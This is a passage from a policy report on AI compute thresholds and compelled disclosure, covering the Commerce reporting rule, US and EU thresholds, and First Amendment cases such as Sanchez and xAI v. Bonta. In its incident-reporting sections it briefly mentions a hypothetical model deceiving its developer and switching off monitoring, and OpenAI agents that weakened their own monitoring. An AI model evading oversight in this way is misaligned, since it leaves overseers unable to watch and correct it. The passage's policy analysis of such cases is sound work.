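Commerce began with a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that combined a numerical trigger with a complete-answer rule. It relied on a power under the Defense Production Act to survey industry. The process would have worked like this:

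1. Every quarter, a company would notify Commerce of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that it had under way or planned for the next six months.
2. Commerce would send the company questions, and the company would have to answer all of them within 30 days.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, and Commerce would keep sending it back until it was complete.
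4. If Commerce wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for longer.

The computing threshold limited which companies would have to answer officials' questions. The questions had to cover the topics in Biden's order but "may not be limited to" them, and the proposal did not let a company skip one because it thought the answer unimportant. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm this for seven quarters.

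Commerce also changed the definition of a cluster. Biden's order had covered only machines in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal dropped the single-site condition and raised the speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Under the proposal, a company probably could not have avoided reporting by splitting its chips between two linked buildings.

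Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time, which would be trivial for a company able to afford a run of this size. The estimate does not cover the risk of a leak, which might worry a developer much more, although the law would have required Commerce to keep the answers confidential.

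The timetable could have let a developer finish training a large model before its next notice to Commerce was due. If a developer filed its April notice on the 15th, decided a week later to train a large model, and started on 1 May, it would reach 10^26 operations on about 30 May at 40% use of a threshold-sized cluster. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, and even if Commerce sent questions that day, the answers could arrive as late as 14 August, about eleven weeks after the model was finished. Most developers plan such expensive runs further ahead, so the six-month forecast would probably have caught nearly all of them.

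Commerce hadn't finalised the rule when the policy database AGORA collected its copy in mid-November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The United States has therefore completed one survey but has no experience of the quarterly system.

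### The voluntary framework

Trump's order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has no compute threshold. It took effect in June 2026 and gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they carry out advanced cyber operations. Participating developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

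Officials learn more of what they want to know from testing a model's abilities than from counting the operations used to train it. But a developer can calculate training compute on its own, while the tests are classified, so it has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The tests also measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus could fall outside the framework.

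The order expressly provides that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, but the line between its approach and licensing is less clear in practice. Hashim and colleagues remark that Senator Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Even so, the order does not require anyone to disclose how much compute a model took.

### Surveys of data centres

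On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual energy survey of every US data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a combined 12,200 hours on the form each year, or about 8.7 hours each. The notice does not list the questions or make clear whether answering will be compulsory. EIA would publish only aggregate figures.

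The total hours are more than twice the 5,000 that Commerce expected AI companies to spend, but EIA would spread them over nearly a hundred times as many respondents. A survey for national statistics must include ordinary data centres because leaving them out would make the national total wrong, so a materiality test for each respondent would defeat the survey's purpose.

In 2024, EIA used emergency powers to impose a compulsory survey on cryptocurrency miners, then stopped after two companies sued and called it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. For data centers, it started instead with three voluntary pilots, as EIA (2026) explained to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had written in support of a mandatory survey.

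The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, sent data-centre developers more than 250 questions after the governor ordered an audit of their water and energy use. Developers answered for 95% of the projects. When ERCOT then asked to publish individual answers from more than 400 projects, only six had agreed by the morning of 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought companies were partly worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to give only the county. The companies could evidently complete a long questionnaire, and their reluctance was mostly about who would read the answers. This is one industry in one state, but it suggests that AI developers may care more about confidentiality than about the number of questions.

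A bill in Congress would make operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental impacts every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the 2024 version would have left reporting optional.

These surveys give only a rough idea of computing power. If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and draws about 1 kilowatt with its share of the server (both round numbers), a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second has 100,000 chips and draws 100 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site has 1,000 chips and would need more than three years at full use to reach 10^26 operations. A 50-megawatt site would need 23 days. But an electricity meter doesn't show whether the chips were used to train one large model or to answer customers' questions. Officials could use the surveys to find sites big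 enough for a frontier training run, but would still have to ask the company what it did there.

### Europe's lower threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of what it needs to reach the American threshold.

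A company can argue that its model is less dangerous than its computing power suggests, and Kodama and Chen note that the European AI Office can waive the safety requirements. The regulator therefore judges how much the model matters, but only after the company has notified the Commission. Under the American deception trigger, the developer makes that kind of judgement.

The Code of Practice adds a Model Documentation Form, in which signatories record the compute they used to train a model and the energy it consumed. They must fill in these fields even if they think an entry is unimportant. A developer may believe, perhaps correctly, that the energy figure is irrelevant to safety, but must still record it. The company mostly keeps the form on file and hands it over on request, unlike an incident report, which is due within days.

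Compute should be easy to report, since developers already have to track it to know whether they have passed 10^25 floating-point operations. Energy use can be harder because a company that rents chips may depend on its cloud provider for the figure, so even a short form can require information that the developer doesn't have.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

Legislators chose compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But compute is only a rough guide to risk. A run that fails halfway and leaves a useless model can still make its developer a frontier developer, because the American laws cover companies that have merely begun to train a model above the threshold. A run below the threshold can produce a model that deserves attention but goes unnoticed.

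The simplest reason a fixed compute threshold can miss capable models is that training methods improve. If researchers find a way to get the same ability from half the compute, a model as good as one that took 1.008 × 10^26 operations would take about 5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. The new model would be no safer, and more companies could afford to build it.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, can widen the gap. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the American threshold and well below the European one. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may gain some of the abilities that worried regulators.

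The compute threshold also affects incident reports. As Kodama and Chen quote it, SB 53 makes developers report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a small distilled model deceived its developer and switched off monitoring, the company might not have to report it, even if it had also trained several much larger models. The small model's own training run would fall below the threshold, though the state could argue that the compute used to train its teacher model should count towards its total.

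Developers also use more compute after the first training run, and a carefully drafted rule can count much of it. Commerce's proposed definition of training included later fine-tuning, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act counted the original run plus any "subsequent substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Compute used when people run the model is harder to include. A model can often get further on a problem with ten million tokens than with ten thousand, but its training compute is the same either way. The extra operations may also happen on a customer's account, months after the developer has filed its report.

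Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still want to keep them. A coverage threshold only has to identify the companies worth questioning, and regulators can then ask those companies what their models can do. New abilities are also most likely to appear first in the largest training runs. If a regulator hears about a dangerous ability in a large model, it may have some months to prepare before cheaper copies spread. This argument depends on the regulator asking good questions soon enough, and a company that reports only its FLOP count gives the regulator little information for doing so.

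Compute is also easier to check than most facts about AI safety. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and a large cluster needs a great deal of electricity. No outside supplier has a comparable record of a near miss inside a laboratory. Biden's order would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

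A compute threshold is probably best used to decide quickly which developers have to answer questions. It is a poor basis for deciding that a particular model, or an incident involving it, doesn't matter.

### Who can change the number?

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of a given size, so a fixed threshold covers developers who are further behind the leaders. As methods improve, dangerous models can also appear below the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the trailing developers but miss more of the dangerous models, and lowering it would do the opposite. It therefore matters who can change the threshold and in which direction.

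Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce redefine the technical conditions for reporting to cover more or fewer developers. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce expected that updates might limit how many more companies it covered, so it was evidently thinking of raising the thresholds. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the new Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If someone had shown that a model trained with 10^25 operations could help build a biological weapon, Congress would have had to pass another law to cover it. Supporters could say that this limit protects small companies from an official who keeps widening his own powers. It also assumes that covering too many developers is the mistake worth guarding against.

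The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is set by statute, so only the legislature can change it, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. Under Trump's framework, the NSA's director can change the threshold at any time, and because the tests are classified, outsiders may not know that it has changed.

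The argument over the right compute threshold resumed in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft federal bill began to circulate in Congress. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). However, Baker Botts describes the policy framework behind the bill as covering only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

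If the bill keeps that test, a start-up with a 10^25 model, $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would have nothing to report. Sacks could still be right about "eventually", because a successful start-up may pass $500 million within a few years. By then it would be a large company, and whether it should have to report would depend less on the compute figure than on what the government wanted to ask. But the financial test could miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, because the company could fall below both limits. The government might then learn of the model only after someone had misused it.

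## How far does free-speech law limit what AI developers can be made to disclose?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what legislators can make a company disclose. It protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. A law that compels a developer to publish information about its models therefore regulates its speech, and the developer can ask a federal court to block it.

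No court has yet ruled on the incident reports or risk summaries that SB 53 requires. The best guides are two disputes over other California laws. In one, a federal appeals court decided in November 2026 which climate disclosures the state could probably require of large companies. In the other, xAI is trying to stop the state from requiring it to describe its training data.

### Three tests for the same question

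A court first has to decide whether the required statement is commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court has described this as speech relating to "the proposal of a commercial transaction", such as an advertisement, but judges disagree about how much more the category covers. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a requirement's chance of being upheld can vary greatly depending on how a judge classifies it.

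If the statement is not commercial speech, the court normally applies strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would work.

Two milder tests apply to commercial speech. The first, which lawyers call intermediate scrutiny, comes from *Central Hudson* (1980). New York had banned an electricity company from running advertisements that encouraged people to use more power. The Supreme Court asked whether the state's interest was substantial, whether the ban directly advanced it, and whether the ban was more extensive than necessary. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest, but struck down the ban because it was more extensive than necessary.

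In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. Under the resulting test, the government may compel a statement that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under this test survive it.

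The legal standard a court applies can decide whether a regulator may require a developer to disclose how many people work on its testing team, even though the question and the burden of answering it are the same under each standard. Under *Zauderer*, the state needs little more than a sensible reason for asking. Under *Central Hudson*, it has to show that the answer actually helps and that a less extensive requirement would not be enough. Under strict scrutiny, the state will probably lose, because the company can argue that the state could have asked for voluntary disclosure instead.

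### How the easiest test became harder to get

Until fairly recently, courts usually reviewed rules requiring businesses to disclose facts under *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court made that practice less certain in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

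The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then held that two more state laws compelled non-commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) it considered a law that made social media companies report on their content policies under headings chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It suggested, however, that the state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing content policies.

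*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned reports that online services had to write on the risks they pose to children and on what they do about those risks. The court blocked these reports too, because they required businesses "to opine on and mitigate the risk" of children seeing harmful content. To comply, a company had to decide which content was harmful and report that opinion.

Both of those laws touched on what people may read and post, so a court could treat them as special. Cases about scientific disputes are harder for AI regulators to set aside. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court acknowledged that people disagreed about the danger, but said the rule did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Later, courts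 rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. On that reasoning, a dispute among experts can make a warning "controversial" even if the public has never heard of the dispute. The same reasoning could apply to warnings about catastrophic risk from AI, since experts disagree a great deal about it.

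Judges also disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. Many use it for any factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosure, and courts have relied on it for cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. Some apply the stricter *Central Hudson* test first and don't reach *Zauderer* if the law passes. A minority would confine *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements, which would probably exclude incident reports to an emergency agency.

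Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be distinguishing, without saying so, between disclosures that tell people how a product works and disclosures that imply it is harmful. They call this a way of understanding the cases, not a rule. If they are right, a requirement to report compute totals is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a requirement to report critical safety incidents, because a developer reporting an incident has to say that its model did something dangerous.

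### Emissions, suppliers and forecasts

The Ninth Circuit gave a much clearer ruling on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge by business groups to two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the opinion said that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

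SB 253 divides emissions into three groups, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines:

- Scope 1: emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers
- Scope 2: emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys
- Scope 3: other indirect emissions, from suppliers, customers and anyone else in its value chain

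Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion held that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech. The reports contain standardised facts about a company's own operations that investors can use. The court compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). It also stressed that the law did not make any company accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

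The court then applied intermediate scrutiny, and the reporting requirement passed. California had substantial interests in informing investors and in cutting emissions. It supported the second with studies that found emissions fell by around 7% to 8% when companies had to report Scope 1 and 2. The businesses argued that the state could have covered only publicly traded companies, or estimated the emissions itself, but the judges did not think the law had to be that narrow. Since the requirement had passed the harder of the two commercial speech tests, they did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

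Even here, the court rejected one of California's arguments, that the reports would stop companies from misleading people about how green they were. It found no evidence that companies routinely misled anyone when they talked about climate change. So a state can't simply assert that an industry is deceptive and expect a court to accept disclosure as the remedy.

The court reached the opposite result on Scope 3 reports. It held that they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and are too loosely connected to the reporting company's own business to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify forcing companies to report. The state could instead rely on voluntary reports or make its own estimates, and it had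 produced no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting would reduce emissions.

The argument that the state could make its own estimates thus failed against the Scope 1 and 2 requirements but succeeded against Scope 3, partly because a company knows more than the state about its own emissions but may know no more than the state about its customers' emissions. The level of scrutiny also mattered. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state can choose the better of two reasonable methods, while under strict scrutiny a less restrictive alternative can be enough to defeat the law.

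SB 261 failed for a different reason. It required companies to assess how future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage might affect them, and how climate change should influence their strategy. The court saw these assessments as predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject, made within a state-prescribed framework. Applying strict scrutiny, it found that California could instead have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly (Crowell & Moring, *Ninth Circuit Declines To Halt CARB's Scope 1 And 2 Disclosure Requirements*, 2026).

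Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws completely, including the Scope 1 and 2 reports. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that facts about a company's emissions do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. This is a serious objection, because investors might find almost anything useful, including the chief executive's health and religious views. Usefulness therefore can't be the only test. The majority would presumably answer that the facts must also be standardised and concern the company's operations. If the Supreme Court sided with Bennett, even a duty to publish a compute total could face strict scrutiny.

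The ruling is preliminary. It decides which claims are likely to succeed, and the district court must still hear the full case and decide whether to sever the Scope 3 duty from the rest of SB 253. The act has a severability clause, which helps the state, but if the judge finds the parts can't stand separately, companies could escape the Scope 1 and 2 duties as well. Petitions for a rehearing were due by 23 November. The decision does not bind courts in New York or Illinois, so judges there could treat the same definition of a critical safety incident differently.

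### xAI and its training data

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians post a high-level summary of the data used to train them. The summary must cover:

- the general sources and characteristics of the data
- how the datasets relate to the system's intended purpose
- their approximate size, for which a range or an estimate is enough
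- whether they include copyrighted or licensed material
- whether they include personal or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data produced by a computer

Developers don't have to publish model weights or the contents of their datasets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* adds that AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law.

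xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked the court to suspend it while the case went on. It argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and also took its trade secrets. On speech, LawAI describes two of its arguments. xAI said that the law discriminates by content because it exempts some systems. It also said that the law was partly about bias in AI, a controversial subject that would rule out the easiest test. LawAI finds the first argument weak, since exempting systems for security and defence doesn't obviously favour any point of view. The second has to get round the text, which requires nothing about bias.

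In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they gave people information for comparing the AI models on the market. He noted that the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony, not a legislator. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" in xAI's evidence.

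But Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, a harder test for the state to meet than *Zauderer*. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the case was too different from *Zauderer*, which involved a misleading advertisement. Under *Central Hudson*, he found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than it needed to. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

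The law's coverage of older models may be one of the weaker points in the state's case. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, it covers models released since 2022, even if they are no longer in regular use. Bernal called the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare products. A summary for a current model can do that, but one for a model that hardly anyone uses any more does little to help customers choose, though it might interest a researcher or an illustrator whose work it contains.

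xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that the summaries would help consumers decide which model to use, and that this is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) published the passage). xAI had told the lower court that consumers don't care about training data. That is really a claim about materiality. If nobody buys or avoids a model because of its training data, the summaries are much harder to connect to a sale.

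Several outside groups supported the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a brief joined by 28 scholars and organisations, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The Knight Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that people need this information both as consumers and as citizens. Including citizens is sensible policy but may not help much in court, since information that matters only to voters is further from a commercial transaction. Outside court, *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summary to the list of ingredients on food. The comparison fits the doctrine well, because an ingredient list gives facts and leaves the buyer to judge them.

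Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug pricing and climate change. The climate decision was *Sanchez*, issued nine days earlier. The drug-pricing decision was probably *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report large price increases to the state. The court had not published a decision in xAI's appeal by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes, but these judges seemed to think that rulings on other industries' disclosures apply to AI.

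### What this could mean for AI reports

These rulings support some reasonable guesses about the duties that AI laws impose or might impose, but a single court decision could prove those guesses wrong.

A duty to publish a model's training compute looks most like Scope 1 reporting, because the figure describes the company's own operations and the company can calculate it by a standard method. AB 2013 already requires developers to disclose the approximate size of the training data, which is one of the two quantities in the usual compute formula. A court would probably call the compute figure factual, and quite possibly commercial, since investors care how much a developer spends on training.

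California would have more trouble showing that publishing the compute figure directly advances safety. It had studies of what happened after companies began to report emissions, but nobody has comparable evidence about compute reporting because the federal scheme barely started. The state could instead say that it wants to inform customers, but a customer choosing between two models would learn more from trying them.

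How free-speech law treats energy figures could depend on who owns the data centre. If a developer runs its own data centre and buys the power, the emissions from that power fall under Scope 2. If it rents chips from a cloud company that buys the power, the same emissions would probably fall under Scope 3, because someone else owns and controls the source. *Sanchez* treats Scope 2 and Scope 3 emissions very differently. A law requiring developers to disclose energy use might be safer if it let those who rent chips report whatever figure their supplier gives them.

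Two of the four items in California's incident report, the date and whether the incident involved internal use, are plain facts about the company's own operations. The short description is also factual if the company only has to say what happened. The fourth item is the reasons the incident qualifies. For an injury, the developer can simply write that a worker broke a wrist, but for deception it has to explain why the model's behaviour "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The court in *Sanchez* approved of the emissions reports partly because they did not make companies attach blame or moral significance to their own conduct. A developer could argue that the deception item requires something close to that, on a question experts disagree about.

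Forecasts are the disclosures most exposed to a free-speech challenge, including any in the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Predicting how likely an AI model is to help kill more than 50 people takes at least as much judgement as predicting climate lawsuits. The state also defines catastrophe, so a company could argue that the law, like SB 261, makes it discuss the future in the state's terms.

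California has a decent answer to a free-speech challenge because SB 53 requires only a summary of whatever assessment the developer has made. That is closer to disclosing an existing policy, which the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require, than to writing a new opinion on demand. Such a loose requirement lets a developer send an uninformative summary, but it may also protect the law in court. The state would give up some of that protection if it used a long list of questions to get better forecasts.

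Misuse by other people raises both the Scope 3 problem and the *X Corp.* problem. Suppose a state asked a developer how often people use its models to spread misinformation. The developer would have to decide what counts as misinformation, one of the categories over which the social media law failed in court. If it had released the model's weights publicly, it would also have to guess what strangers do with their copies. But the state could ask how many accounts the developer closed last quarter for breaking the developer's rules. Officials would learn quite a lot from that number, and the developer would only be counting its own acts under its own policy.

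Sokhansanj and Arnold give legislators much the same advice for public disclosures: ask for facts, connect them to the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. This approach has a serious drawback for a safety regulator. An official who wants to prevent a disaster needs to know what the developer's engineers think might go wrong, which is often more useful than any number on the form.

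### When only the regulator reads the report

Bernal's analysis and *Sanchez* both concerned direct public disclosure, but SB 53's incident reports are confidential. There are good reasons to treat confidential reports more leniently. Customers don't read them, so the state isn't using the company to send the public a message, and nobody could mistake the reports for the company's advertising. Courts also have not generally treated having to fill in tax returns or census forms as a serious free-speech injury.

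Confidential reports are still subject to the First Amendment, though. The California law in *NetChoice* required companies to give the state's attorney general their reports on risks to children on request, but exempted those reports from public disclosure. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state said it would keep the names private, but the Court still required the rule to fit its purpose closely. It thought the state had hardly used the names to detect fraud and could have requested them when investigating a particular charity. The case was about donors' freedom to associate, a very different issue from disclosing a software company's test results, and a court could easily limit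 it to groups like charities. But it would be an awkward precedent for an AI regulator that routinely collected much more information than it used.

Confidential reports may also be harder to classify as commercial speech. In both *Sanchez* and the xAI case, the court applied a milder test because it considered the disclosures commercial, on the grounds that investors or customers could use them. That reasoning doesn't cover a report that only an emergency agency reads. A developer could therefore argue that such a report is not commercial speech and that the requirement to file it should get strict scrutiny. The state would reply that a company should not have more protection against confidential reporting than against public disclosure. The state's position seems more sensible, but the developer could cite *NetChoice*, and neither of the 2026 cases resolves the question.

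A developer that sued over confidential reports would also be showing customers and investors that it had gone to court to avoid telling the state about deaths and stolen model weights. The reports are short, too, and a company looking for a test case would do better to challenge a law that made it publish an opinion.

### Does a materiality limit make a law safer?

Limiting a law to material information seems likely to help it in court. Courts ask whether the law is more extensive than necessary under *Central Hudson*, and whether it is unduly burdensome under *Zauderer*. If the regulator wants to know about dangerous failures, a company can fairly ask why it must also report the size of its testing team. A law that requires only information that would affect the regulator's decision largely avoids that objection.

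The limit also means that somebody has to decide what is material, and if the company decides, the law adds an opinion to what it must disclose. The two laws in *Sanchez* illustrate this. SB 253 requires a full count of emissions, with no exemption for those a company considers unimportant, and for Scope 1 and 2 that requirement survived despite its breadth. SB 261 defined climate-related financial risk as a *material* risk of harm to a company's finances. Although SB 261 asked for much less, at least in principle, the court blocked all of it. The court objected to the predictions and value judgements as a whole, not to the word "material" in particular.

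Securities law is the obvious counterexample, since it has required American public companies to judge materiality for decades and the system has survived. Those companies judge what would matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy, sell or vote, which ties the judgement to a transaction and so fits the idea of commercial speech. A judgement that a model's lie "materially increased" catastrophic risk has no such tie, even though the word is borrowed from securities law.

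It also matters whether the company has to write its judgement down. Under some materiality thresholds, staff decide whether an event is important enough and, if it is, report the facts. Filing the report implies that the event was material, but the company doesn't have to argue the point. California's form goes further by requiring the developer to explain why the incident qualifies. The state could drop that item for near misses, or say in the statute that filing a report is not an admission about risk, and lose little information, because officials can draw their own conclusions from the facts.

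The difference would have mattered to OpenAI when its agents weakened their own monitoring. OpenAI could have answered factual questions about whether any agent had switched off or weakened monitoring, when, and for how long, without knowing why it happened. It couldn't have applied the deception trigger without knowing why. If the state could fine OpenAI for misjudging the risk, the company would also have an incentive to describe the episode in the way it thought officials preferred, which is a kind of pressure that free-speech law is supposed to prevent.

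A complete-answer rule avoids this problem only if its questions are factual. Asking "How many times did a model disable logging last quarter?" is fairly safe. Asking "How likely is your next model to cause a catastrophe?" is riskier, even though a company must answer both questions in full. Including both kinds of question could also put the factual ones at risk. According to Crowell & Moring, the majority in *Sanchez* noted that the defect in the Scope 3 duty is present in every application of SB 253 unless the trial court severs that duty. A legislature that added one question about catastrophe to thirty-nine factual ones would therefore want to be very sure that a court could strike out that question alone.

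## When may a regulator require a complete answer to every question?

A company that receives forty factual questions from a regulator may object that it thinks only six matter. American courts have usually rejected this kind of objection for more than seventy years. They ask whether the information is relevant to something the agency may lawfully investigate, which is much easier to show than that the information would affect a decision. EU courts apply a test that sounds stricter, whether the information is necessary for a stated purpose, but the European Commission has won its recent cases too.

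### The salt makers' reports

The American test comes from a dispute between Morton Salt and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC had ordered Morton Salt and other salt producers to stop certain trade practices. An appeals court upheld a modified version of the order and told the companies to report within 90 days on how they were complying. A few years later, the FTC demanded new, much more detailed reports to check that the companies were still complying. Morton Salt refused and accused the agency of fishing for evidence.

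In *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the US Supreme Court sided with the FTC. It reasoned that agencies that enforce the law may "satisfy themselves that corporate behavior is consistent with the law", even if they have no particular suspicion. The US Supreme Court set three conditions for a lawful demand:

- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
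- The information is reasonably relevant.

An agency can meet all three without showing that any answer would change what it does next. Suppose it wants to know whether developers supervise their models properly, and asks how often each one reviewed its monitoring last year. That question is relevant even if every developer replies "monthly" and the agency then does nothing.

The conditions exclude some demands. In *Federal Trade Commission v. W Turner*, the court refused to enforce an FTC subpoena because the agency lacked the authority to issue it. The FTC wanted to find out whether Glenn Turner, who was already under an FTC order, had enough money to be worth suing on behalf of consumers. Breadth is a weaker objection than lack of authority. In *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961), the Eighth Circuit enforced subpoenas that a lower court had narrowed, reasoning that breadth alone does not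 excuse noncompliance if the material is relevant.

A company that thinks a demand is excessive must first ask the agency for easier terms, and can't simply leave a question blank. Morton Salt had not asked, which counted against it. Much of the argument about which questions matter therefore takes place between lawyers and agency staff, who can agree to drop a question or accept a sample.

### Forms with no optional questions

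The US economic census is one of the clearest examples of a complete-answer rule. The Census Bureau runs it in years ending in 2 and 7, and federal law requires those in charge of a business to answer every question completely and correctly, to the best of their knowledge. A bakery can't skip the question on floor space because its floor is small. The fine is up to $500 for refusing to answer and up to $10,000 for a wilfully false answer. In return, the bureau may use the answers only for statistics.

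Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the abandoned 2024 compute rule, lets the President require companies to provide information for administering the act and for studying whether industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department uses it for compulsory surveys of whole industries. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Congress added two restrictions that resemble a materiality test, but they bind the government rather than the company. Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data.

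Whether section 705 authorised the compute rule is also open to argument, and no court settled the question. Critics thought Congress had meant the act to keep factories supplying the armed forces, not to support permanent quarterly oversight of software companies. The government could reply that an AI model able to break into military networks obviously matters to defence.

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer specific written questions in special reports, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it used it to ask seven companies how they tested companion chatbots, including for effects on children.

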